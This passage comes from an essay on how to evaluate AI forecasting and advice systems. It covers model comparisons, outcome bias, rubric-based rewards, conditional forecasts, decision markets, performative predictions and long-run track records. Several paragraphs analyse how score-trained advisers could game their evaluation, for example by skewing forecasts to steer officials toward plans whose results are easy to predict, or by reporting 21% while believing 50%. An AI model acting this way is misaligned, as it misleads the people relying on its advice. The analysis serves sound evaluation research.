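The other case that Liptay's team describes in detail shows how much a forecast still depends on noticing relevant facts. The question was whether Brazil's lower house would approve a bill on recycling and the reuse of materials by the end of 2025. The house had repeatedly scheduled the vote without holding it, and the agent gave approval a 30% chance. But Brazil was about to host COP30, the United Nations climate summit, and the government had a strong reason to want an environmental law to show its guests. FutureSearch's system took this into account and estimated 70%. The house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened.

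In its first run, the agent made 17 searches, mostly about bill numbers and procedure. None mentioned the summit or the climate, and the agent never looked into why the government might want the bill now. In the second run, a broader search turned up the summit, but the agent still put the probability at only 35%. So it missed the decisive fact in the first run and gave it too little weight in the second. The two runs scored nearly the same, so a tester who saw only the scores would not know which weakness to fix.

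In one run, the four models worked from ready-made research notes, to try to separate research from judgment. The table compares their results in that run with their results when they did their own research.

| Model | Brier score, own research | Brier score, same notes | Discrimination, own research | Discrimination, same notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 | 0.073 | 0.061 |
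| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 | 0.057 | 0.068 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.163 | 0.039 | 0.056 |

Much of Opus's lead came from finding better information, since it lost that lead when it could no longer search. The other three discriminated better with the notes than with information they found themselves. On these figures, an official who wants a system to research a dispute itself would choose Opus, but one whose staff supply the research would do better with Gemini. Gemini's score on the same notes improved further, to 0.129, with a longer prompt that contained forecasting advice. The longer prompt made no difference to Opus when it did its own research.

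The experiment separates research from judgment less cleanly than its design suggests, though. Deciding to search for "COP30" requires a theory of what the Brazilian government wants, so when someone else prepares the notes, that person has made part of the strategic judgment.

### Asking how a forecast could be wrong

Liptay's team also looked for habits that distinguished the better forecaster. A language model read each written explanation and ranked ten practices by prominence, such as comparing a case with similar past cases. The list came from a research project on human forecasting, which had taught the practices to its volunteers. Asking how the forecast might turn out wrong ranked in the top three in 38% of the explanations from FutureSearch's system, compared with 4% to 10% for the Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini agents. Considering other perspectives ranked in the top three 20% of the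 time for FutureSearch's system and at most 5% for the others.

A strategist should have this habit, but the comparison is weak evidence that it produced the better forecasts. FutureSearch's system wrote its explanations to a fixed structure, as Liptay's team acknowledges, while the other agents wrote freely. If the structure asks for possible errors, they will be prominent whether or not they changed the forecast. The ranking also has only three top places. Describing the search for information took one of them in 94% of the Opus agent's explanations but only 38% of those from FutureSearch's system, so other practices had to fill that place more often in the FutureSearch explanations. The team's experts considered the comparison on searching unrealistic and left it out of the main chart, but leaving it out doesn't remove its effect on the other ranks.

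### Grading the result and grading the reasoning

People find it hard to judge a decision without being influenced by how it turned out. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a doctor decides to perform a heart operation that carries a known risk of death. Participants rated the decision as better when told that the patient had survived than when told that he had died, although the doctor had known the same things in both versions. *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking* (2011) cites a definition that avoids this mistake by equating the quality of a decision with its likelihood of success rather than with whether it succeeded.

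The same bias could affect how people judge the Nigerian case. If the union had gone on strike on 3 November, the agent's recorded reasoning would seem sound. The agent believed what the president said and recalled that recent warning strikes had mostly led to indefinite ones, including a strike of about eight months in 2022.

Scores for single forecasts can mislead in the same way. If an event has a 70% chance, a careless forecaster who says 95% beats a careful one who says 70% whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Over many such questions, the careful forecaster scores better on average because the Brier score is proper. But averaging works only where there are outcomes. On an unsettled judgment, people can grade only the reasoning, so it matters whether those grades are any good.

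*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the quality of forecasters' written explanations predicts their accuracy, using 55,463 human forecasts from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. GPT-4o scored each explanation from 0 to 2 on 60 patterns, including statistical reasoning, oversimplification and extreme confidence, and the team fitted a formula that combined these scores into one grade. The grade had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters over a season. If these quantities followed a bell curve, which they do only roughly, the better-graded of two forecasts would be the more accurate one about 56% of the time, and the better-graded of two forecasters about 67% of the time. GPT-4o's input also included the forecast probability, so part of these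 correlations may come from that number rather than the explanation.

The grade was more useful for identifying bad reasoning than for identifying the best. Accuracy relative to the crowd improved by 0.09 on the Brier scale across the bottom third of grades, but by only 0.01 across the middle third and 0.02 across the top third.

On part of the same data, human ratings predicted accuracy less well than the automatic grade did. Other forecasters in the tournament had rated some of the explanations for usefulness, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, against 0.23 for the automatic grade. The raters strongly preferred long explanations, although length had almost nothing to do with accuracy. They also hardly marked anyone down for extreme confidence, which was the strongest warning sign once the other patterns were taken into account. This weakness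 would cause trouble if developers trained a model on such ratings. In a later study with a different rating scale, however, people's ratings were slightly better than the automatic grade for single forecasts.

### Rubrics for AI forecasts

AI researchers have begun to score forecasting agents on their reasoning as well as their results. The simplest method is a checklist. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) checks for six reasoning habits, such as combining several factors into one estimate, but states that this doesn't measure overall reasoning quality.

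*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun et al., 2026) scores the answer, the evidence and the reasoning separately. After each question resolves, AI agents identify the events that led to the outcome and the articles that reported them. The evidence score is the share of a forecaster's sources that appear among those articles. When forecasting agents could search and also had to draw a diagram of causes, the score was 63% for correct forecasts and 48% for incorrect ones. When they could search but drew no diagram, the scores were 64% and 62%.

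The standard comes from hindsight. An explanation of why Nigeria's lecturers did not strike will probably leave out most of the articles that made a strike look likely, and a careful forecaster would have read those too. A sound forecast that turned out badly may therefore get a low mark for evidence, which reintroduces outcome bias. The explanations also contain mistakes. Human checkers accepted 68% of the 492 events they reviewed and rejected 23% for factual errors.

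Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, grade a forecasting agent's work without using the outcome. The agent researches in stages, and at the end of each stage it writes a summary and discards the raw pages. A second model grades every stage on the choice of searches, the handling of evidence, the inferences, the basis for the probabilities and the accuracy of the summary. Grades run from 0 to 1, but a stage with an invented fact or a similarly serious fault gets −1. The team used these grades as the training reward, so they didn't have to wait for the events to happen.

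Before training, Chai and colleagues checked 150 attempts by leading agents at 30 questions and found that attempts with reasoning errors were correct about as often as attempts without them. They conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. But they would also have seen this result if the errors they looked for had little effect on the forecasts. With only 30 questions, it's hard to tell which explanation is right.

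The training results somewhat support their reading. The better of two trained versions of a 35-billion-parameter model scored 0.151 on 229 ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.198 for the original. On 126 prediction market questions it scored 0.147, still behind the market's 0.134. All 26 of its forecasts above 90% confidence on those market questions were correct. But the rubric wasn't enough by itself. An agent that didn't work in stages scored 0.197 on ForecastBench after training with the same method and rubric, almost no change.

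### Taking a rubric to unsettled questions

It is tempting to validate a rubric on forecasts and then use it to grade the official's 500 unsettled judgments. Chai and colleagues work out what an ideal rubric would have to do. Let $V_k$ be the final reward the agent can expect, given everything it has done before stage $k$. The ideal grade for that stage is

$$r_k^* = V_{k+1} - V_k$$

which is the amount by which the stage raised the expected result. Suppose the agent could expect a final Brier score of 0.25 before a stage and 0.16 after it. If the reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed, the stage earns 0.09. It earns this even if the event then goes the other way and the actual score is 0.64, so a rubric of this kind would be free of outcome bias.

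The team proves that training on such grades pushes a model in the same direction, on average, as training on outcomes, and with less noise. An imperfect rubric also helps if its errors are smaller than the noise it removes. But the formula is a theoretical target, and the team doesn't show that its own rubric meets it. Testers could check this for forecasts by comparing grades with results, but nobody can do so for the claim that the railway leaders were bluffing.

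Using the rubric there assumes that the features of a good forecast are also the features of a good judgment of another kind. Some may be, since ignoring contrary evidence is probably a bad sign in an argument about almost anything. But one of the most useful patterns in the study by Karvetski and colleagues was attention to timing, which matters a great deal when a question has a deadline and hardly at all when the ministry asks whether a wage is fair. Their formula carried over to a second forecasting study with different people and questions, with correlations of 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters. This is encouraging, but the questions in both studies were about events with dates.

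Another difficulty is that a model trained on the rubric may learn to write explanations that merely display the rubric's patterns, because it is rewarded for the patterns themselves. Forecasters may well have tried to follow the patterns too, since some of the 60 came from the tournament's training materials, but the leaderboard ranked them by the accuracy of their forecasts and not by their explanations. Chai's team could rule out that its model had learned only to display the patterns, because the model's forecasts improved. That check would not be possible on unsettled questions, where there would be no forecasts to examine.

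A rubric could still help with screening. If bad reasoning stands out as clearly in unsettled judgments as it did in the tournament, the official could set aside the worst-argued of her 500 judgments, but she couldn't use a high grade to work out the probability that the rest are right.

### Whether good forecasters make good decisions

Forecasting arguably covers most of what matters in strategy. An adviser who can't tell a threat from a commitment will give bad advice about negotiations however many options she thinks of, and the BTF-2 review shows that forecasting questions expose this weakness. Testers can also extend the questions to other steps in strategic judgment. For example, they could ask each system in September to list ten developments that might trouble the ministry by Christmas, then check which lists included the ones that actually did.

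In the opposite case, competent advisers mostly agree about the middle steps and differ in the others. Suppose two advisers both give a strike a 60% chance. One recommends a bigger pay offer. The other has noticed that the drivers are angrier about the rosters than about pay, and suggests changing those at almost no cost. Their forecasting records could be identical. If strategists differ mostly in this way, forecasting questions don't test what the official most needs to know. None of the work on BTF-2 can settle this, because none of it involved asking anyone to propose an option.

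Direct evidence on whether good forecasters decide well is scarce, and the best comes from investment. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which teams made forecasts about 100 shares and funds every four weeks for nearly a year. For each asset, they gave the probability that its return would rank in each fifth of the 100, and they also stated how they would invest. The organisers found no clear connection between accurate forecasts and good investments. On average, the best forecasters chose rather inefficient portfolios, and the best investors submitted less accurate forecasts. Most teams took far more risk than the accuracy of their forecasts justified, so their overconfidence affected the size of their bets as well as their probabilities.

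The contest is poorly suited to detecting a connection between forecasting skill and investment returns. Markets are very hard to predict, and only 38 teams forecast better than a benchmark that treated all the assets alike. Most of the other teams had no forecasting skill that could have improved their investments, and luck strongly affects a single year's returns. Still, the result is consistent with the biology experiment, in which a model trained to give good probabilities chose no better than models without that training when asked directly which experiment to look at next.

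Weather forecasters have long distinguished the quality of a forecast, which is how well it matches events, from its value to someone who has to act on it. *Wind Energy* (2013) applies the distinction to power supply and notes that nobody had clearly established how much operators, especially those who use forecasts badly, would benefit from better ones.

Even an official who uses forecasts perfectly can gain more from a forecast with a worse score. Suppose a ministry can make a €10 million pay offer that would certainly prevent a strike costing €50 million. It should make the offer whenever the chance of a strike exceeds 10/50, or 20%. If the true chance is 50% and the system forecasts 30%, the ministry still makes the right decision. If the true chance is 25% and the system forecasts 15%, the ministry wrongly withholds the offer and loses €2.5 million on average. The first error adds 0.04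 to the expected Brier penalty, while the second adds only 0.01.

Testers could directly measure whether a system's decisions fit its forecasts by asking for both. Before a possible rail strike, for example, a system could state the probability of a strike and how many replacement buses the ministry should hire at a given price. Anyone could then calculate whether the number of buses fits the probability, without waiting to see whether the trains run.

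## Advice on actions when only one option is tried

Suppose the system advises the labour ministry to offer railway workers a 4% pay rise, because it estimates the chance of a December strike at 20% with the offer and 60% without it. The ministry makes the offer and the workers don't strike. Testers can score the 20% forecast but not the 60% one, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the offer. Yet the advice was based on the difference between the two forecasts. If the chance without the offer was also 20%, the offer did not reduce the risk of a strike, but the system's score would be the same.

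Both numbers are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if someone takes a stated action. Once the ministry chooses one action, the question about the other is void, and a betting market refunds everyone who bet on it. No later event can settle the counterfactual question of what would have happened without the offer. Because advice compares options, at least half of the forecasts in every comparison can't be scored.

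### A perfect record that helps nobody

Imagine that 100 cities consider a job-training scheme that has no effect. The 50 cities with strong economies adopt it, and 80% of them meet their employment targets. The 50 with weak economies don't adopt it, and 40% of them meet their targets. A forecaster who gives every adopting city an 80% chance of success and every other city 40% is perfectly calibrated. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, which is better than the 0.24 from forecasting 60% for every city.

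The mayor of a weak city now asks whether to adopt the scheme. Going by these forecasts, it would raise the chance of success from 40% to 80%. The chance would actually stay at 40%, and the city would have paid for the scheme.

Statisticians write $P(\text{success} \mid \text{adopt})$ for the success rate among cities that adopt the scheme, and $P(\text{success} \mid do(\text{adopt}))$ for the rate if someone made all the cities adopt it. Here

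$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{adopt}) = 0.8$$

$$P(\text{success} \mid do(\text{adopt})) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$$

and the rate if someone made all the cities refuse it is also 0.6. The mayor needs the $do$ version, but the forecaster's record tests only the other.

A second forecaster ignores the scheme and forecasts from the economy alone, giving cities with strong economies 80% and those with weak ones 40%. These are the same forecasts for the same 100 cities, so the two forecasters have identical records by every measure. They disagree only about what would happen if a weak city adopted the scheme or a strong one dropped it, and all those questions are void. Adding ten thousand more cities that chose in the same way wouldn't show which forecaster is right.

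The same problem can hide a real benefit. Suppose ministries make early pay offers only in tense disputes, where an offer lowers the chance of a strike from 70% to 50%, and make none in calm disputes, where the chance is 20%. A calibrated forecaster gives a 50% chance of a strike with an offer and 20% without one, and a careless reader concludes that pay offers cause strikes.

The results would be easier to interpret if some strong cities had refused the scheme and some weak ones had adopted it. If 10 of each had done so, 72% of adopters and 48% of the other cities would have succeeded. Comparing only the strong cities, testers would then find that 80% succeeded with or without the scheme, so the apparent benefit would vanish. Testers can control in this way for recorded factors, such as unemployment or tax revenue, but not for unmeasured ones, such as the mayor's competence.

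### What a decision gives away

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight applies this argument to proposals for making decisions with conditional betting markets. In the main example, a board chair considers firing Elon Musk as head of Tesla and asks people to bet on the share price if he goes. Bettors may think his successor would do slightly better, but they may also have heard rumours that the chair hates Musk and wants to ruin him. If she fired him, the rumours would look true, and she might go on to damage the company. Bettors would then bet on a low share price given that he is fired, even though firing him would by itself raise it.

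These bettors correctly answered the question of what to expect after hearing that the chair had fired Musk. The earlier post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* makes the same point with an imaginary case in which an election and a nuclear attack both depend on whether Kim Jong Un is still in power. Developers who train an AI system on conditional forecasts with a proper scoring rule reward it for picking up such clues. If ministries tend to make generous offers when they have private warning of a strike, a well-trained system will treat an offer as a sign that a strike is more likely and raise its forecast. This will improve its calibration but make its forecasts less useful to an official deciding whether to make an offer.

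In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the economist Robin Hanson considers this problem avoidable. In 1999 he proposed using conditional markets to advise decisions, and he later called their use in government futarchy. In his analysis, the bias arises when someone decides using information that came out after people made their forecasts. He would therefore let people who know what the decision maker knows take part in the market, and announce the time of the decision shortly beforehand, so that no new information comes out between forecast and choice.

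Bolton Bailey turned one of Dynomight's thought experiments into real markets. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B is rigged to give the same result on every flip, with a 59% chance that the result is heads. Traders bet on heads for each coin, and the organiser flips only the coin with the higher price and cancels the bets on the other. A day before the markets close, everyone learns which kind of coin B is. Before that day, someone can pay 90 cents for a bet that pays $1 if B lands heads, with little risk. If B always lands heads, its price rises, the organiser flips it, and the bet pays $1. If B always lands tails, its price collapses and the buyer gets a refund. Traders bid far more for B than for A, although they knew that A was more likely to land heads.

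The prices were right by the time the markets closed. Dynomight then described a version in which the revelation comes at a random time, so the distortion can last until the decision. Hanson agrees that prices would be badly biased in both versions, but says organisers can avoid such set-ups. If they don't know when they will decide, they can open a new market before each possible date, with "wait" as a third option.

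Hanson's remedy could work for the official's own decisions. She can give the system the ministry's files, ask for both forecasts, and decide the same day. If the system has all the information that affects her choice, the choice itself adds no information, and the difference between the forecasts reflects the system's estimate of what the offer would achieve. But she may not be able to list everything that affects her, such as an informal hint from the minister. Testers who build a benchmark have a harder task because their conditional questions are about other people's decisions, and they can't control when those people decide or what they know.

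### Choosing at random on purpose

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines a decision market as a set of conditional prediction markets, one for each action, together with a rule that turns the forecasts into a decision. The obvious rule, taking the action with the best forecast, gives forecasters a reason to lie.

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a project manager who will hire one of two developers. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she reports this honestly, she earns nothing, because the manager will hire B, whose forecast she can't improve, and her correction to A's forecast will be void. If she instead pretends that B is incompetent and pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A and pays her for improving A's forecast,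 and her lie about B is never scored because B isn't hired.

A single AI adviser could learn something similar from the Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose one plan has a 5% chance of success and another has 60%, and the official always follows the plan with the higher forecast. If the adviser is honest, she takes the better plan and its expected score is 0.24. If it instead forecasts 5% for the bad plan and 4% for the good one, she takes the bad plan and its expected score falls to about 0.05. Training on the score would therefore favour steering her towards plans whose results are easy to predict, even if those plans nearly always fail.

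According to Chen and colleagues, Othman and Sandholm were the first to study this problem formally. They found that a suitable scoring rule can get a single expert to name the best action honestly. But when several experts forecast in turn and the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy for every expert.

Chen's team shows that the solution is to leave every action some chance of being chosen. If $d_a$ is the probability of taking action $a$ and $s_a$ is an ordinary proper score for the forecast about it, the expert receives $s_a/d_a$ when the decision maker takes that action. Her expected score is then

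$$\sum_a d_a \times \frac{1}{d_a}\, E[s_a] = \sum_a E[s_a]$$

which is what she would expect if every action were tried and scored. The probabilities cancel out, so she has no reason to influence the choice. In the hiring example, the correction to A's forecast is worth 0.01 on the Brier scale. If the manager hires A only 5% of the time, the expert receives 20 times the usual amount on those occasions, and $0.05 \times 20 \times 0.01$ is again 0.01.

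The team also proves that every action must have some chance of being chosen. Otherwise, two experts who disagree only about an action that can't be chosen will always get the same scores for the same reports, so no scoring rule can give each of them a strict incentive to report her own belief.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that choosing at random sometimes makes the decision maker take an action that is forecast to be worse. A manager who hires the weaker developer 5% of the time lowers the average chance of success by only half a percentage point. But the rarer the random choice, the larger the multiplier. At 1% it is 100, so one unlucky forecast about a rarely chosen action can lose or earn someone a large sum, and the theory assumes that experts don't mind such risks. Testing calibration is also slow. If the ministry takes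 the less favoured option in 5% of cases, testers need about 2,800 decisions to collect 140 scored forecasts about it, even if the system gives 80% in every one.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used scores of this kind in simulations to train software agents that each held part of the information needed for a decision. Thousands of trials are easy to run in a simulation. A ministry could randomise small, frequent choices, such as which depots get a new roster first, but no government would choose a national pay offer at random. The method alone also doesn't deal with advisers who care which option wins, such as a consultant who hopes to run the training scheme. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops separate scoring rules for them.

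### Trials and natural experiments

A randomised trial shows the outcomes of both options for groups of cities, but not for any single city. Suppose a lottery assigns the job-training scheme to half of the strong cities and half of the weak ones, and 60% of cities succeed both with and without it. The two forecasters who had identical records when the cities chose for themselves would now get different scores.

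| Forecaster | Brier score when cities choose | Brier score when a lottery decides |
|---|---|---|
| Says 80% with the scheme, 40% without it | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Says 80% for strong economies, 40% for weak ones | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first forecaster now scores worse than the 0.24 it would get by saying 60% every time. Testers could therefore ask an AI system to forecast trial results before publication and check whether its confidence about effects is justified.

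Randomised trials need many cities or people, so they can't test a one-off decision such as how to handle a national railway dispute. They are also expensive, and their results come too late when effects take decades. People mostly randomise measures that are cheap and unlikely to hurt anyone, so an AI's good record of forecasting trial results would come mostly from modest measures such as letters and training courses.

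Natural experiments are another source of answers. If a government pays for training only in cities where unemployment is above 8%, a city at 8.1% gets the money and one at 7.9% doesn't, though the two are otherwise much alike. The difference in their later results is a fair estimate of what the money achieved, and a system can forecast it before the statistics appear. But someone has to find such a cutoff and show that cities couldn't adjust their figures to get over it, and the estimate is little evidence about cities far from 8%. The forecast is also scored against an economist's estimate, which others may dispute. Dynomight notes that many such statistical techniques have counterparts in the design of markets, but that all have drawbacks.

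### How well people and models predict experiments

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed all 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024 on a platform where people forecast the results of experiments. The projects received 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects of the treatments on average, but the average forecast was quite a good guide to the actual effect. Academics did slightly better than other people, while expertise in the field made no difference. Some people were consistently more accurate. But those who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate, so an official who listened to the most confident people would have got worse advice.

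Language models have produced similar results. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* covers 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer as various Americans would after seeing each experimental group's material, then compared the simulated answers between groups. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 in *AI Forecasting* for the 2024 version of the study, which used slightly different data.

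GPT-4's training data could have included information about the experiments, so the team separately checked the studies that had not been published or posted by the model's training cutoff. The correlation remained high for those studies.

GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the size of the effects, which a high correlation doesn't reveal. If three leaflets raise support for a pay settlement by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is double the true effect. An official could rely on the model to pick the best leaflet, but not to decide whether any is worth printing.

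The correlation may also overstate the model's skill because it combines effects from different studies. A model could score well by predicting which topics produce larger effects, without being able to predict which of several messages works best on one topic. The team also tested 15 megastudies, which compare many treatments for the same purpose and so are closer to an adviser's task. The correlations across the 606 effects in these megastudies were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

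In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 past experiments. For studies the models had never seen, the training brought the best model's predictions 36% closer to the distribution of people's answers. But a model can closely match people's answers and still fail to predict the effect of a treatment. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this point in its title. If 55% of people support a settlement without a leaflet and 60% support it with one, a model that predicts 57% for both groups is within 3 points each time but misses the effect entirely.

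*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls simulated participants unreliable substitutes for real ones and mainly studies using a model's predictions to assist randomised experiments. Researchers still measure real people, but use the predictions to remove some of the random variation between them. Predictions that have a correlation of 0.5 with people's answers can reduce the number of participants needed by about a quarter, and the experiment still gives a sound answer even if the predictions are worthless. This is a good way to use a forecaster that nobody fully trusts, but it requires someone to run the experiment.

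In machine learning, researchers can often try both options. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of research ideas that competing teams had tried on the same benchmark. Models had to pick the idea in each pair that had scored better. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters chose correctly in 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Before training, it chose correctly in only 20% to 30%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. It probably often failed to give a usable answer, so the improvement over that score means little.

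The test pairs came from the same years as the training pairs, so the model could have learned which techniques were in fashion. Mule and colleagues therefore tested it on 705 pairs from other areas of machine learning, with results published from 2024 onwards, and on 1,750 pairs that another team had collected. They report that its skill carried over to both. Still, a public ranking lists only ideas that worked well enough for someone to report them. An official who asks the model to choose between ten proposals would also be including ideas that would have failed without anyone reporting them.

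These studies mostly tested whether forecasters could rank effects or estimate their size. To test confidence, testers would need to ask hundreds of questions about trials still in progress, such as "How likely is it that letters will raise attendance by at least 2 points more than phone calls?", and score the answers in the usual way.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Advice is hard to score because it is meant to change what happens. In the earlier example, the ministry could prevent a €50 million strike with a €10 million offer, and should make the offer whenever the chance of a strike was above 20%. Suppose the system correctly forecasts a 50% chance of a strike if the ministry does nothing. The ministry makes the offer and no strike follows. The system then gets a penalty of 0.25, even though its forecast was correct and led the ministry to make a worthwhile offer.

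No other forecast is calibrated either. Let $q$ be the published forecast and $g(q)$ the chance of a strike after the ministry has read it. A forecast is calibrated only if $g(q) = q$. Here any forecast above 20% leads to an offer and makes the chance zero, while any forecast of 20% or less leaves it at 50%. The best expected score comes from a forecast just above 20%, such as 21%, which has a penalty of 0.04. A system trained on these scores would learn to report 21% even when it estimates a 50% chance of a strike without an offer.

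In other cases, several forecasts can be calibrated at once. Suppose the union's members hear the ministry's forecast and start preparing for a strike if it is above 50%, which raises the chance of a strike to 90%. Otherwise, the chance is 20%. Forecasts of 90% and 20% would then both be calibrated. The expected Brier score is 0.09 for the 90% forecast and 0.16 for the 20% forecast. Lower scores are better, so the Brier score rewards the system for making a strike more likely. This can happen without any bad intentions, because a more certain outcome is easier to predict.

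Researchers call such predictions performative. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of voters who respond to predictions about an election. Testers usually avoid the problem by keeping forecasts from anyone who could act on them, and most benchmark forecasts are too obscure to influence a government. The scores are therefore easiest to interpret for forecasts that nobody used.

Asking for conditional forecasts helps somewhat. If the system gives a probability of 50% without an offer and 0% with one, the ministry's decision no longer makes the system look wrong. But once the ministry makes the offer, nobody can score the 50% forecast.

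### Good rankings and good decisions

*From Checker to Forecaster* (Manchuliantsau, 2026) presents RouteCast, a program that ranks strategies for start-ups before their outcomes are known. Language models propose the strategies as chains of steps and collect the evidence. A fixed formula then calculates the ranking, so a persuasive explanation can't directly change it. The program stores the ranking until the results are known.

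The formula for a strategy's value multiplies the rewards of each step by its chance of success and subtracts its cost. For two steps it is

$$EV = -c_1 + p_1\,(-c_2 + p_2 V)$$

where $c$ is the cost of a step, $p$ its chance of success and $V$ the value of reaching the goal. With costs of 1 and 2, chances of 80% and 50%, and a goal worth 10, the strategy is worth 1.4. If the model simply leaves out the risky second step, the value rises to 7. Manchuliantsau found this weakness in the program and plans to publish a way to detect it. Policy memos have the same weakness when they don't mention the hardest step.

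The only test so far, from July 2026, used companies that the start-up programme Y Combinator backed between 2012 and 2014. Of 26 cases, 5 had mixed results, which left 6 successes and 15 failures. The table shows how often each ranking put a success above a failure (the AUC, called AUROC in the biology experiment).

| Ranking by | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RouteCast | 0.756 | 0.471 to 0.980 |
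| A simple formula | 0.700 | 0.406 to 0.948 |
| A language model, company names hidden | 0.678 | 0.419 to 0.897 |
| A language model, company names shown | 0.761 | 0.515 to 0.944 |

Matching each of the six successes with each of the 15 failures gives 90 pairs. RouteCast ordered 68 of them correctly and the simple formula 63, but RouteCast's interval includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The language model did better when it could see the names, which suggests that it remembered what happened to the companies, though with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. Hiding the names may not have been enough to prevent recognition, since the list of cases flags four of the six successes as recognised but only two of the 15 failures. Manchuliantsau, who is developing a commercial version, doesn't claim that the test shows an advantage over language models.

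The test's main limitation for an adviser is that it compared different companies, each of which had followed only one strategy, while RouteCast is meant to compare strategies that one company could follow. Even a perfect AUC would show only that the program can tell promising companies from weak ones, not that any company would have done better with another strategy. More cases would not fix this.

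Manchuliantsau distinguishes good ranking and calibration from value for decisions. A ranking has value for decisions if acting on it leads to better results than some other way of deciding. The forecaster whose numbers made the useless scheme look good ranks the cities fairly well, with an AUC of 0.71, and is perfectly calibrated, but a mayor who follows the forecasts gains nothing. The RouteCast test gives weak evidence of good ranking and no evidence of calibration or value for decisions.

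Testers can measure the value of advice directly by randomising who receives it. A ministry could show officials the system's advice in a random half of its disputes, withhold it in the rest, and compare the results. Officials can still choose any option, and nobody has to know what would have happened otherwise in a particular dispute. But if officials working alone settle 60% of disputes without a strike and the advice raises this to 70%, testers need about 360 disputes in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At 50 disputes a year, that would take more than 14 years.

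## Long-run consequences and the limits of short-run track records

A pay rise for railway workers may still affect fares, public debt, and which lines stay open in 2050. Suppose the system tells the official, with 80% confidence, that the railways will carry fewer passengers in 2050 than they do now. She can compare this forecast only with the system's record on questions that resolved within three months.

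A good short-run record can hide large errors about the long run. If an event has the same chance $f$ of happening every year, regardless of what happened before, its chance of happening at least once in $T$ years is

$$1-(1-f)^T$$

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a century, compared with 39% if the yearly chance is 0.5%. Yet a system that forecasts 0.5% when the true chance is 1% adds only 0.000025 to its expected Brier score on a one-year question, and BTF-2 can't reliably detect differences much below 0.004.

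Practice on short-run questions may teach bad habits. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives the example of expecting things to change more slowly than people think, which works well over months but might mislead over decades. The FutureSearch questions would teach this habit, since institutions almost never carried out announced plans within three months. Sempere also imagines that a pandemic or other large catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who always says 0% has a perfect score until the catastrophe comes, while one who correctly says 2% scores slightly worse. The chance of 25 years without a catastrophe is $0.98^{25}$, or about 60%, so after 25 years the first forecaster probably still looks better.

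### A tournament about humanity's future

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out whether people's forecasting accuracy over a few years is related to their views about the rest of the century. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. The tournament covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants worked through four stages and could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

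The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views. With the disagreement unresolved, a difference in accuracy might have been a reason to trust one side more.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two sides had done about equally well. The institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below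 the typical participant.

Individual participants did no better than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have beaten the no-change forecast, but there was no sign that they beat the trend forecast.

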